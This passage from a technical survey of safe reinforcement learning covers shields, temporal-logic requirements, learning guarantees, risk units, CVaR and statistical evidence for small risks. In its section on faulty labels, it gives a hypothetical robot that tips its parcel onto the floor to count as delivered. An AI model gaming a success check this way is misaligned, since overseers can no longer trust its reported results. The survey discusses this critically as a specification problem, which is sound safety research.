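RECREG earned more reward than the 2025 shield in every task, but only the shield has a proof that it preserves the best policy. An agent under that shield has to learn a level for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes training harder. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by no more than the reported margin of error.

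For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the transition probabilities with a neural network that predicts future states, and estimate risk by simulating runs with it. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, this version received more reward than the other methods they tested and had few violations. The claim that it is safe depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which the agent can improve only by collecting more experience.

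## Requirements written in temporal logic

All the methods so far start from a list of bad states. Some rules can't be expressed as such a list because they depend on what happened earlier. Under the rule "after a spill, do not enter the kitchen until it is cleaned", the kitchen is a bad state only between a spill and its cleanup. The usual approach is to write the rule as a formula, turn the formula into a machine that tracks the relevant history, and add the machine's memory to the agent's state.

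### Formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes runs through labels on the states, such as "bad", "goal" or "kitchen". A formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. The main symbols are ¬ (not), □ (always) and ◇ (eventually):

- □¬bad means that no state of the run is bad, which is a safety property.
- ◇goal means that the run reaches the goal at some point, which is a liveness property.
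- □◇recharge means that at every point of the run a recharge still lies ahead, so the robot recharges infinitely often. This is also a liveness property.

The kitchen rule is □(spill → (¬kitchen W clean)), where → means "if … then" and W is the *weak until*. After a spill, the robot has to stay out of the kitchen until the label "clean" appears, or forever if it never does. The ordinary until, U, also requires "clean" to appear eventually. With U, a robot that stayed out of the kitchen would still violate the formula if nobody cleaned up the spill.

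An automaton checks such a formula by reading the labels of each state as the run unfolds. It has a finite number of modes. The kitchen rule needs three, assuming that the robot is never in the kitchen when a spill happens:

- **Normal.** A spill changes the mode to "closed".
- **Closed.** The label "clean" changes the mode back to "normal". Entering the kitchen without that label changes it to "broken".
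- **Broken.** The automaton never leaves this mode.

A safety property is *regular* if a finite automaton can recognise every violation. The flag that Huh and Yang add to the state is an automaton with two modes, and the step counter for a deadline is an automaton with one mode per count. "Never hand over more parcels than you have collected" is a safety property but not a regular one, because the automaton would have to count without limit.

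### The product MDP

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) gives the standard way to combine an automaton with an MDP. Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a mode of the automaton. When the agent moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and moves from q to q′. The automaton for the kitchen rule adds no randomness, so the transition probability is still P(s′ | s, a).

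The risk of breaking the rule is then the probability of reaching a bad state in the product:

- ρ(s, q) = 1 if q is "broken"
- ρ(s, q) = 0 if s is the goal and q is not "broken"
- ρ(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s′, q′) in every other state

This is the earlier Bellman equation with a larger state, so the same training methods and shields apply. A robot with 100 positions now has 300 states. The robot can update the mode from the labels it observes, so it doesn't need a model of the product.

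Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut passes through the kitchen. On 20% of trips, the robot hears about a spill before it chooses a route, and nobody cleans the kitchen during the trip. If the "broken" mode also covers falls, the risks at the start are:

| Mode at the start | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Closed | 1 | 0.01 |

A policy that uses only the robot's position can't distinguish the two rows, so its average risk on the shortcut is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With a permitted risk of 0.05, it can take the shortcut on at most 15% of trips, for an average cost of about 4.41. A policy that also uses the mode can take the detour whenever the kitchen is closed and the shortcut on 56% of the other trips. It then takes the shortcut on 44% of all trips, for an average cost of 3.22, the same as without the kitchen rule.

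### Requirements that no episode can settle

For □◇recharge, the automaton accepts a run if it visits a certain mode infinitely often. A finite episode is not enough to tell whether it does, because the robot may stop recharging, or start recharging regularly, after the episode ends.

Whether a run satisfies the formula depends on which states it visits infinitely often. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) defines an *end component* as a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, where those actions connect every state in the set to every other and never lead out of it. In a finite MDP, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, whatever the policy. If an end component contains a charger, the agent can recharge infinitely often with probability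 1 by staying in the component and choosing permitted actions at random. The highest achievable probability of satisfying □◇recharge is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component.

For example, suppose the robot keeps working after its delivery and can go back and forth forever between the goal and a charger. The probability of recharging infinitely often is then 0.9 for the shortcut, 0.99 for the detour and 0 for staying put.

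Now suppose that the robot has a 0.1% chance of falling on each lap between the goal and the charger. The goal and the charger no longer form an end component, because every run eventually leaves the loop. The probability of recharging infinitely often drops to 0 for every policy. The robot would still complete a 100-lap test about 90% of the time.

### Why the usual learning guarantee is impossible

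*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this sensitivity to small probabilities rules out the standard guarantee for learning algorithms, even for the formula □¬bad. The guarantee, called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), applies to an algorithm that outputs a policy after every step of experience. With high probability, all but N of those policies must be within ε of the best achievable value. N may depend on the numbers of states and actions, the formula, ε and the required confidence, but not on the transition probabilities, which the algorithm isn't given. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

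Their proof uses a small family of MDPs, which one can picture as a robot that has to wait forever without falling down the stairs. It starts on landing A and can move to landing B, but it can't go back unless the experimenter resets it. One landing is perfectly safe, and on the other the robot falls with a small probability u at every step. The robot doesn't know which is which.

1. If A is safe, staying there forever has a safety probability of 1. Staying on B leads to a fall with probability 1, however small u is. If B is safe, the robot should move there at once.
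2. No policy is within 0.4 of the best in both cases. If A is safe, such a policy has to stay on A forever with probability at least 0.6. But if B is safe, the same policy falls with probability at least 0.6, so its safety is at most 0.4.
3. Suppose an algorithm has the guarantee with N = 1,000,000 and a confidence of 0.9. Let u be 0.00000005. In either case, the first 2N + 1 steps then pass without a fall with probability just over 0.9.
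4. As long as there is no fall, the two cases produce identical experience. In each case, the guarantee and the absence of a fall hold together with probability at least 0.8. So if neither landing were slippery, there would be a chance of at least 0.8 that at most N of the first 2N + 1 policies were bad for a safe A, and the same chance for a safe B.
5. These two chances add up to more than 1, so both events must sometimes happen together. At most 2N of the policies are then bad for either case, which leaves at least one that is good for both. Step 2 shows that no such policy exists.

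For a larger N, a smaller u gives the same contradiction. The example also shows why we can't always tell from data whether a risk is below a threshold. The risk of staying on A is either 0 or 1, but even after two million steps without a fall, we can't tell whether it is below 0.05.

The difficulty comes from counting falls that take an average of 20 million steps to happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risk on the slippery landing is about 0.000005, so both landings are nearly optimal. Without discounting, the risk there over 10,000 steps is still only 0.0005.

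Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is some number of steps H after which every run has either definitely satisfied it or definitely violated it. "Reach the goal within 30 steps" is finitary, but □¬bad, ◇goal and □◇recharge are not. For every non-finitary formula, they construct two families of MDPs that correspond to the two landings.

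### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Adding a deadline makes the formula finitary, which fully restores the guarantee. Without a deadline, the designer needs to know something about the transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.001. The chance of spending 3,000 steps on a slippery landing without a fall would then be at most about 5%, so a few thousand steps are nearly conclusive. Alur and colleagues cite PAC methods whose sample requirement depends on such a minimum. They also cite a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu that requires knowing only which transitions are possible. In the standby example, that knowledge would immediately show which landing is slippery.

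Křetínský and colleagues argue that assuming a known minimum is realistic in many settings. This assumption is plausible for a protocol that tosses coins, but much less plausible for a robot on a wet floor.

Without such knowledge, one can still ask for convergence in the limit, meaning that the policies eventually approach the best one, with no bound on how long this takes. Most methods aim for this by translating the formula into rewards. The obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the product, but this favours frequent visits over guaranteed ones. Suppose one route leads with probability 0.5 to a loop with a recharge every 10 steps, and otherwise to a dead end. Another always leads to a loop with a recharge every 1,000 steps. The average reward per step is 0.05 for the first route and 0.001 for the second, although only the second satisfies □◇recharge with probability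 1.

Alur and colleagues describe a better translation, which Hahn, Perez and others published in 2019. Each visit to an accepting state ends the run in success with a small probability x, and the agent maximises its chance of ending this way. If x is small enough, the best policy for this new problem is also the best for the formula, but how small x has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. With x = 0.01, the loop that has a 0.1% chance of a fall on each lap scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91. A robot that could instead reach a perfectly safe loop with probability 0.9 would choose the risky loop, whose true probability of success is 0. To avoid this mistake, x has to be below about 0.009, or below about 0.00009 if the chance of a fall is 0.001% per lap.

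*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) groups several such methods as "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives because each is correct only when its settings are at a limit that no training run reaches.

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) removed the unknown setting by translating the formula into a long-run average reward. They prove that this can't work in general if the reward depends only on the current transition, but that it does work with a *reward machine*, an automaton that determines rewards from the history. Their machine assigns rewards based on which transitions the agent has seen so far. They also prove that a learning algorithm for average rewards converges when applied to the resulting problem, so LTL requirements are learnable in the limit without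 prior knowledge of the probabilities. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the convergence proof doesn't bound the number of samples.

### Maximising one requirement while limiting another

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, add a threshold. Their requirements are *ω-regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the infinite runs that satisfy them, which includes everything LTL can express. Given two such requirements L and L′, the problem is to

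maximise P(L) subject to P(L′) ≥ p

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first is always safe and reaches a target half the time. The second is more likely to both reach the target and stay safe, but it enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. An agent that maximises the probability of doing both always takes the second action. If a separate constraint requires it to stay safe with probability at least 0.9, it can take the second action on at most a quarter of runs, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

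As with the robot's mix of three choices, the best policy may need to make one random draw and remember the result. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a junction where it can turn left or right. It should maximise the probability of turning left infinitely often, but with probability at least 0.9 it must turn left only finitely often. If it turns left with the same positive probability at each visit, it turns left infinitely often with probability 1 and breaks the constraint. If it never turns left, the probability it should maximise is 0. The best policy draws once at the start, choosing with probability 0.1 to turn left at every visit and with probability 0.9 to turn right at every visit. Wagner and colleagues prove that a single draw between two stationary policies is always enough for one constraint. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, no draw is needed.

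When the transition probabilities are known, they find the policy as follows:

1. Form the product of the MDP with two automata, one for L and one for L′.
2. Find the end components, and mark those in which the agent can satisfy L, L′ or both.
3. Solve a linear program whose unknowns include the probability of moving between the largest end components and the probability of settling in each kind of marked component.

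When the probabilities are unknown, the agent estimates them through exploration that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and solves the same program for the estimated MDP. Wagner and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint both tend to zero with probability 1. During learning, however, the violation can reach its maximum. In the example of the two landings, both look perfectly safe in the estimated MDP until the first fall, so the resulting policy may have a true risk of 1.

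They also extend the translation to average rewards. Translating L and L′ separately doesn't work, because the machine of Le and colleagues gives an average reward of 0 to some runs that satisfy the requirement. With only one requirement this is harmless, since another optimal policy collects the full reward, but a constraint may force the agent into the unrewarded runs. They therefore add actions for announcing the end component where the agent intends to stay. Two machines with a shared memory then give a reward of 1 per step for L, for L′ or for both, as long as the agent keeps to its announcement. An optimal policy for the constrained average-reward problem is also optimal for the original problem.

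The memory is finite but enormous. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 40,000 possible transitions, so the record of which ones have been seen can take 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, although it changes at most 40,000 times in a run. The main text contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well either method works beyond very small problems.

### Earning reward under a requirement that must hold

In other work, the agent earns an ordinary reward while satisfying an ω-regular requirement with probability 1. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem may have no best policy. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it works, with a discount factor of 0.9, and must eventually go to the charger, where it earns nothing more. If it works for k steps first, its return is 10 · (1 − 0.9ᵏ). Working one step longer always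 increases the return, but working forever violates the requirement, so the return can get arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that a policy can get within any ε of this upper limit by pursuing reward for k steps and then switching to a second policy that satisfies the requirement with probability 1. For the robot, k = 44 brings the return within 0.1 of the limit. A stationary random policy that goes to the charger with probability 0.001 at each step does about as well, with a return of about 9.90. Both policies satisfy the requirement with probability 1, but the random policy takes 1,000 steps on average to go to the charger. If the battery lasts for only 200 steps, the designer should have specified a deadline.

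Křetínský and colleagues use a similar idea for average rewards when the agent must learn the transition probabilities and rewards. They assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible and the minimum transition probability. In their example, one action satisfies the requirement if the agent takes it infinitely often, while another may give a higher reward. The agent tries each action n times to find out which gives the higher reward. If the other action does, the agent then repeats a cycle of K steps with that action and one step with the required action. With K = 99, the required action takes up 1% of the steps. Within a single end component, such a policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and, with any chosen confidence below 1, achieves an average reward within ε of the best.

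For a known MDP, Zeitler and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time. For larger problems, they translate the requirement into a penalty and use ordinary reinforcement learning. In their experiments, an agent that breaks the safety rule, or hasn't met the requirement by the end of an episode of T steps, receives

−r_max / ((1 − γ) · γᵀ)

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. At step T, the discounted penalty equals the largest return that any run could earn, so a run that fails can't end with a positive total.

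This does not force the agent to satisfy the requirement with probability 1 if outcomes are random. Suppose one policy never fails and earns 90% of the largest possible return, while another earns all of it but fails at the end of 1% of episodes. The second policy still scores higher, at 99% after the penalty. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward and suitable settings exist for each problem, so the designer still has to find them.

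They tested the method on simulated aircraft that follow a leader. The agent earns reward by using an experimental controller but needs a safer one to avoid collisions. It has to reach a target region, and in one task it must first pass two obstacles. In another task, two aircraft have to keep returning to the region without coming too close to each other. The table gives the share of successful episodes and, in brackets, the reward as a percentage of its maximum. SAC is another standard training algorithm, and the baseline includes only the penalty for breaking the safety rule.

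| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, baseline | 2% (78) | 20% (94) | 0% (99) |
| PPO, full penalty | 100% (53) | 100% (89) | 100% (59) |
| SAC, full penalty | 100% (49) | 100% (93) | 0% (100) |
| CPO | 100% (41) | 0% (24) | 12% (23) |

Only PPO with the full penalty succeeded on all three tasks, but CPO trained for about 2 million steps and the other methods for about 8 million. Zeitler and colleagues also selected the baseline policy with the highest reward but, for the other methods, the policy with the highest success rate, which may widen the gap in success between them. Their training curves use 100 random starting positions per policy. If the table does too, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The task for two aircraft also only approximates "infinitely often" with finite episodes. Once both aircraft have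 visited the region, the episode ends in success with a fixed probability, and otherwise they have to visit it again.

In another test, a satellite had to move to a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. The best policies used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum when there was no obstacle and 37% more when there was one. An obstacle shouldn't make the task easier, so the difference mainly reflects variation between policies.

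### Limiting the chance of a high-risk state

LTL describes single runs, so an LTL formula can't contain a condition such as "the robot is in a state from which its risk is above 5%". Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, can express such conditions because it allows probability thresholds inside formulas. For example,

P≥0.8 [ □ P≥0.95 (¬bad W goal) ]

means that, with probability at least 0.8, the robot never enters a state from which its probability of avoiding bad states until it reaches the goal is below 0.95. This is a compromise between limiting risk only at the start and limiting it in every state. The delivery robot violates the inner condition as soon as it takes the shortcut, where its safety is 0.9, and on the 1% of detours that end in a fall. If it always sets off, it can therefore take the shortcut on at most 19% of trips, for an average cost of about 4.23. The cost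 was 3.22 with a limit of 0.05 at the start alone, and it is 5 if the limit rules out the shortcut entirely.

Finding a policy for an arbitrary PCTL formula is very hard. For slightly richer logics, no algorithm can solve the problem in general when policies may use memory and randomness. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an algorithm for Continuing PCTL, which is part of the safe fragment of PCTL. In the safe fragment, a finite amount of behaviour is enough to reveal any violation. Continuing PCTL allows nested thresholds, "and" and a restricted weak until, but not "or" or "next".

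Their construction extends the safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield from one probability to several. Each state carries a promised probability for every temporal condition in the formula, and a true or false value for every part that a state can satisfy. At each step, the policy chooses action probabilities and new promises for every possible successor. For the formula above, the choices have to meet three local conditions:

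- The promise for "¬bad W goal" is at most the average of the promises in the successors, unless the robot is already at the goal. In a bad state it is 0.
- The inner threshold counts as true only where this promise is at least 0.95.
- The promise for the outer condition is 0 wherever the inner threshold is false, and elsewhere at most the average over the successors.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold in every state the policy can reach, each promise is a lower bound on the corresponding probability. This follows from the same averaging argument as for the Lyapunov function.

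The algorithm, CPCTL-VI, requires a known MDP. It keeps a set of achievable promises for each state, starting with those that some policy can satisfy with certainty, and repeatedly works backwards from successor states to their predecessors. For every combination of promises it finds, it also provides a policy that achieves it. If some policy meets the formula with all its thresholds raised slightly, the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds. If no policy meets the formula, the procedure as listed never stops. The algorithm doesn't maximise a separate reward.

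The experiments used two small grids, 7 by 7 and 9 by 10, in which a robot had to reach a goal over slippery ground without touching the unsafe borders. The inner threshold was 0.6, and the algorithm maximised the outer probability. The experiments did not include a comparison with other methods because no earlier algorithm handles such formulas. On the smaller grid, the best policy took the right-hand corridor. Compared with the left-hand corridor, it had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe state but a lower chance of passing through a high-risk state.

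A smaller example in the paper shows this trade-off with exact numbers. One route leads to safety half the time and otherwise to a junction with a 50% risk of reaching the bad state, so its total risk is 1/4. Another leads directly to safety with probability 2/3 and to the bad state with probability 1/3. If both thresholds are 7/12, the first route fails because half its runs pass through the junction, where the chance of staying safe is only 1/2. The second route passes, although it is more dangerous. The nested formula counts a run through the junction as a failure even if it ends safely, so it is unsuitable for a designer who only wants to avoid the bad state.

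## Why the requirements are hard to specify

All the methods so far assume that someone has already specified the requirement by labeling bad states and success and choosing the thresholds δ and p. A training method can meet that requirement exactly and still produce a robot that nobody wants, because the labels leave something out or the thresholds mean something other than what the designer intended.

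### What the labels miss

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that registers every fall on the detour but only 40% of the falls on the shortcut, where the steps are shallow. The labelled risk of the shortcut is then 0.04 instead of 0.1. With a permitted risk of 0.05 and a required success of 0.9, the robot takes the shortcut every time, although the true risk is twice the permitted level. The success label can also be wrong. If a parcel counts as delivered once the robot's tray is empty, the robot can tip it onto the floor at the start. The labelled success is 1, the labelled risk is 0 and the cost is near zero, so this policy scores better than any policy that actually delivers the parcel.

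Labelling errors do more damage in training than in a one-off measurement, because training searches for the lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement, and policies with dangers that the labels miss often have a low cost. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper calling for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, lists this gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons for concern about advanced AI. The paper calls for specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A threshold has this property, since a robot with a labelled risk of 0.04 gains nothing by lowering that risk. But the robot still minimises its cost, and we saw earlier that cost-minimising policies tend to use up the whole risk allowance. Training therefore still favours a dangerous policy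 if a faulty label makes it acceptable and it has a lower cost than the alternatives.

Another remedy is to have someone other than the agent's designer supply the labels, using information that the agent lacks. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and knows where the items and people are. An outside authority requires it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The authority attaches a device that observes each guest's identity and age, and what they have received. The device runs an automaton for the rule, gives the robot extra reward when its behaviour satisfies the rule, and sends the robot the automaton's current mode. The paper shows that, under general conditions, the robot can learn to conform as far as possible without representing anyone's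 age.

This lets a regulator write a rule without knowing how the robot perceives the world. But an extra reward doesn't set the probability of serving a minor, and the robot still has to identify minors correctly, which requires some clue that correlates with age. If two guests look identical to the robot, it can't treat them differently, just as the feed tank's controller couldn't respond to a level missing from its state.

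### Movement in place of progress

Designers can also disagree about what to call a requirement. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) write that their liveness property "requires system states to keep changing". Their examples include a robot that should stay above a certain speed and a laser sensor that should always rotate. They encode the property as a reward that gives the agent 1 at every step for each chosen quantity whose size exceeds its threshold.

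"The speed always stays above the threshold" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a single slow step violates it permanently. It doesn't require the robot to arrive anywhere. If an episode lasts at most 30 steps and ends on delivery, a robot rewarded only for moving would earn 2 on the shortcut, 20 on the detour and 30 by driving in circles.

The definition suits some machines. A rotating sensor has no final state to reach, so its designer wants a condition on every step, and a reward at every step is easier to learn from than one at the end of an episode. But someone who reads "we verified liveness" or "we trained for liveness" in a paper may wrongly take this to mean that the agent will eventually finish its task.

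### Risk per trip, per step or per year

A permitted risk means little without a unit. A risk of 0.001 per trip gives a 63% chance of at least one fall over 1,000 independent trips, and the same risk per step gives that chance over 1,000 independent steps. A hospital with 20 robots that each make 50 trips a day reaches 1,000 trips every day. To keep its daily chance of a fall below 5%, the risk per trip has to be about 0.00005. If falls share a cause, such as a wet floor, they cluster on a few bad days, but a risk of 0.001 per trip still averages one fall per 1,000 trips.

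The unit can also change how two policies compare. Per trip, the shortcut is 10 times as risky as the detour, with a risk of 0.1 compared with 0.01. Per step, it is 100 times as risky, because the shortcut takes 2 steps and the detour takes 20. A limit per episode also depends on where an episode ends. An operator who counts each floor of a ten-storey building as a separate episode can keep to a limit of 0.001 while the risk of the whole trip is almost 0.01.

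Most of the methods in the previous sections leave δ to the user. Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that it should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. One format they mention is a *societal risk curve*, which gives the acceptable number of events per year for each magnitude of harm. A designer can convert this number into δ. If the people in the hospital accept one fall per year and the robots make 365,000 trips a year, the permitted risk per trip is about 0.0000027. That is about 365 times stricter than the limit of 0.001 in the shielding experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. δ therefore depends on the size of the fleet, so a limit that was acceptable for a trial with one robot may not be acceptable for twenty.

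### Thresholds that no policy can meet

A designer who sets δ and p separately may choose values that no policy can satisfy. For the delivery robot, the detour has the highest ratio of success to risk, with a success probability of 0.99 and a risk of 0.01. If δ is 0.005, the robot can take the detour on at most half of its trips, so its success probability can't exceed 0.495. The two thresholds are compatible only if p is no greater than either 99δ or 0.99.

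When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program immediately detects that the requirements conflict. The conflict is harder to recognise during training. A learned multiplier keeps rising if no policy meets the limit, but it also rises for a long time if such a policy exists and the agent hasn't found it yet.

Even with compatible thresholds at the start, an agent can get into a state where every action breaks the limit. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by the lowest risk that each action allows over the next h steps:

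- In a *safe* state, every action is within the user's threshold.
- In a *critical* state, some actions are within it and others are not.
- In a *dangerous* state, no action is within it, although nothing bad has happened yet.
- In an *unsafe* state, the violation has already occurred.

With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 30 steps, the delivery robot's starting state is critical. The state one step along the shortcut is dangerous, because the risk there is 0.1 whatever the robot does. The classification also depends on the horizon h. If h is too short, a state can look safe until it is too late to turn back, as when the ghosts encircled the shielded agent in Pac-Man.

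In dangerous states, their shield permits only the safest available action, and they mention a predefined action such as braking or landing as an alternative. Either is sensible, but the agent then no longer meets the requirement, and someone should be told. Rieder and her co-authors therefore add small decision trees that explain the shield. In one example, an agent at position 3 approaches an obstacle at position 7 and tries to keep its speed. The explanation shows that this would put it at position 5 after the next step, and that even braking from there would lead to a collision within two steps. Such explanations can help people notice a badly chosen threshold or label, but they don't determine whether to accept more risk or less success.

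### Scratches and explosions

A risk limit treats all bad states as equally bad. Suppose a fall on the shortcut scratches the robot, for a damage score of 1, while a fall on the detour wrecks it, for a score of 50. A risk limit of 0.05 still rules out always taking the shortcut and allows the detour, although the expected damage is 0.1 on the shortcut and 0.5 on the detour.

*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte et al., 2019) limits the severity of the worst outcomes using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For α = 0.05, the worst 5% of shortcut trips all have a damage of 1, so the CVaR is 1. On the detour, the worst 5% includes the 1% of trips that end in a fall, with a damage of 50, and another 4% without damage, so the CVaR is 0.01 × 50 / 0.05 = 10.

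| Worst share α | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

Let g(s) be a number for how badly state s violates the constraint, such as how far the water in a storm tank stands above its limit. The requirement is then

CVaR_α( max over t of g(sₜ) ) ≤ r

where the maximum picks out the worst moment of each run. The ordinary risk limit is a special case. If g is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is 1 exactly on the runs that enter a bad state. With α = 1, its average is the risk ρ, and r plays the part of δ.

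A CVaR limit is harder to explain than a limit on the probability of failure. "At most 5% of trips end in a fall" is easy to understand, but "the average damage on the worst 5% of trips is at most 5" involves two numbers and a damage scale. Limiting the average damage on the worst share α of runs to r implies that at most a share α of runs have damage above r, but the reverse doesn't hold. The scale is the more serious problem. Centimetres of floodwater need no explanation, but anyone who sets a scale that includes both a scratched robot and an injured patient has to decide how much worse the injury is.

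CVaR is also harder to compute. A policy that is optimal at the start may stop being optimal later, much as in Haviv's example, so the state must also include the current risk level. Chapman and colleagues also replace the maximum with a sum of exponentials, because sums are easier to handle. For m numbers yᵢ, the quantity (1/γ) · log Σ exp(γ · yᵢ) is at least as large as the largest of them and exceeds it by at most log(m)/γ. Here γ controls the accuracy and is not a discount factor. With 31 states and γ = 10, the excess is at most about 0.34. The substitution overestimates the damage, so the method may reject safe starting states. Raising γ reduces the excess but can cause numerical problems.

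A simpler specification, with a separate probability limit for each class of harm, is often enough. For example, the limit might be 0.1 for scratches and one in a million for injuries. This has the form of a societal risk curve and is easy to understand. But the strictest limits are the hardest to check, because they apply to the rarest events.

### Evidence for small risks

If the requirement is that the robot never falls, one fall shows that it has failed. A requirement that the risk of falling be at most 0.05 per trip is harder to check, because no single run can show that the robot exceeds that limit. Even ten falls in 50 trips are possible at a risk of 0.05, although the chance of ten or more is only about 0.02%. A designer therefore has to specify both the acceptable risk and how much evidence is enough to judge whether the robot meets it.

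Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, make this part of the requirement. The designer states a required probability of staying safe, here 1 − δ, and a required confidence c. They test a trained policy by Bayesian model checking, which gives every possible value of the unknown safety probability a plausibility and updates it after each run:

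1. Before the first run, treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.
2. After s safe runs and v runs with a violation, the plausibility of a value q is proportional to qˢ · (1 − q)ᵛ. This is the Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1.
3. Compute the confidence, which is the share of this distribution above 1 − δ.
4. Accept the policy if the confidence is at least c, reject it if the confidence is at most 1 − c, and otherwise run another episode.

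If s runs produce no violations, our confidence that the violation probability is within a limit δ is 1 − (1 − δ)ˢ⁺¹, so we can calculate how many clean runs a given limit needs.

| Permitted risk | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 298 |
| 0.001 | 2,994 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

A robot that makes 50 trips a day would take about 164 years to make three million trips, and one fall would raise the required number to about 4.7 million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If each mile counts as a run, the formula gives that conclusion a confidence of 63%, which fits "probably", but a regulator may want more. Any estimate from failure-free runs also assumes that future conditions resemble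 those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues add that their conclusion could stop being true if other drivers started to behave more aggressively around such cars.

The confidence also depends on the starting assumption in step 1. Treating all safety probabilities as equally plausible gives an initial confidence of 5% that the risk is below 0.05, and of one in a million that it is below one in a million. With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.95, a single fall within the first six runs makes the procedure reject the policy. The detour, whose true risk is 0.01, therefore has at least a 5.9% chance of being wrongly rejected. Belzner and Wirsing say that the rates of both kinds of mistake are at most 1 − c, here 5%. That bound holds on average over policies distributed according to the starting assumption, not for each one. A designer with good reason to expect a low risk could start from a different distribution,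 but would have to justify it.

Belzner and Wirsing use the same confidence during training. The learner gives more weight to reward when its confidence of meeting the limit is high, and more weight to safety when it is low. Confidence is a better signal than the estimated risk alone, because that estimate is 0 after either two safe runs or 2,000.

Learned risk functions have no such safeguard, and they are least reliable for rare events. In 10,000 training runs, a risk of 0.1 produces about 1,000 failures, which gives an estimate with a typical relative error of about 3%. A risk of 0.001 produces about 10 failures, and the error rises to about 32%. A risk of one in a million will most likely produce none, so the network's estimate depends on how it generalises from other states, with no data to correct it.

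Optimisation then makes the error worse. Suppose 20 routes each have a 0.02 risk of a fall, and the designer tests each one 100 times. There is about a 94% chance that at least one route shows no falls, so a designer who picks the route with the best record will usually pick one with an estimated risk of 0. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh runs removes this bias, which is a good reason to keep verification separate from training, as Belzner and Wirsing do.

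For very small risks, the best available approach is to test the parts of a system separately. Dalrymple and colleagues point to fault trees, which calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If an accident requires two independent sensors to fail in the same run, and each fails once in 1,000 runs, the combined rate is one in a million. About 3,000 runs without a failure for each sensor support that figure, while testing the pair together would take about three million. But the calculation depends on independence. If fog disables both sensors once in 10,000 runs, the combined rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate, and 3,000 runs will probably not include the fog.

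### Labelling the states of a language-model agent

A robot has a position, so someone can mark unsafe places, such as stairs, on a map. Unsafe states are harder to specify for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads an instruction, chooses actions such as searching the web or moving an object, and reads the results. The agent's history is mostly text, and any harm may come from what a sentence leads someone to do later.

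Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world outside the conversation, so labelling it would require a very detailed model of that world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, for a particular use, one can often find a substitute that is easier to specify, and that limited hand-written rules are already routine for controllers.

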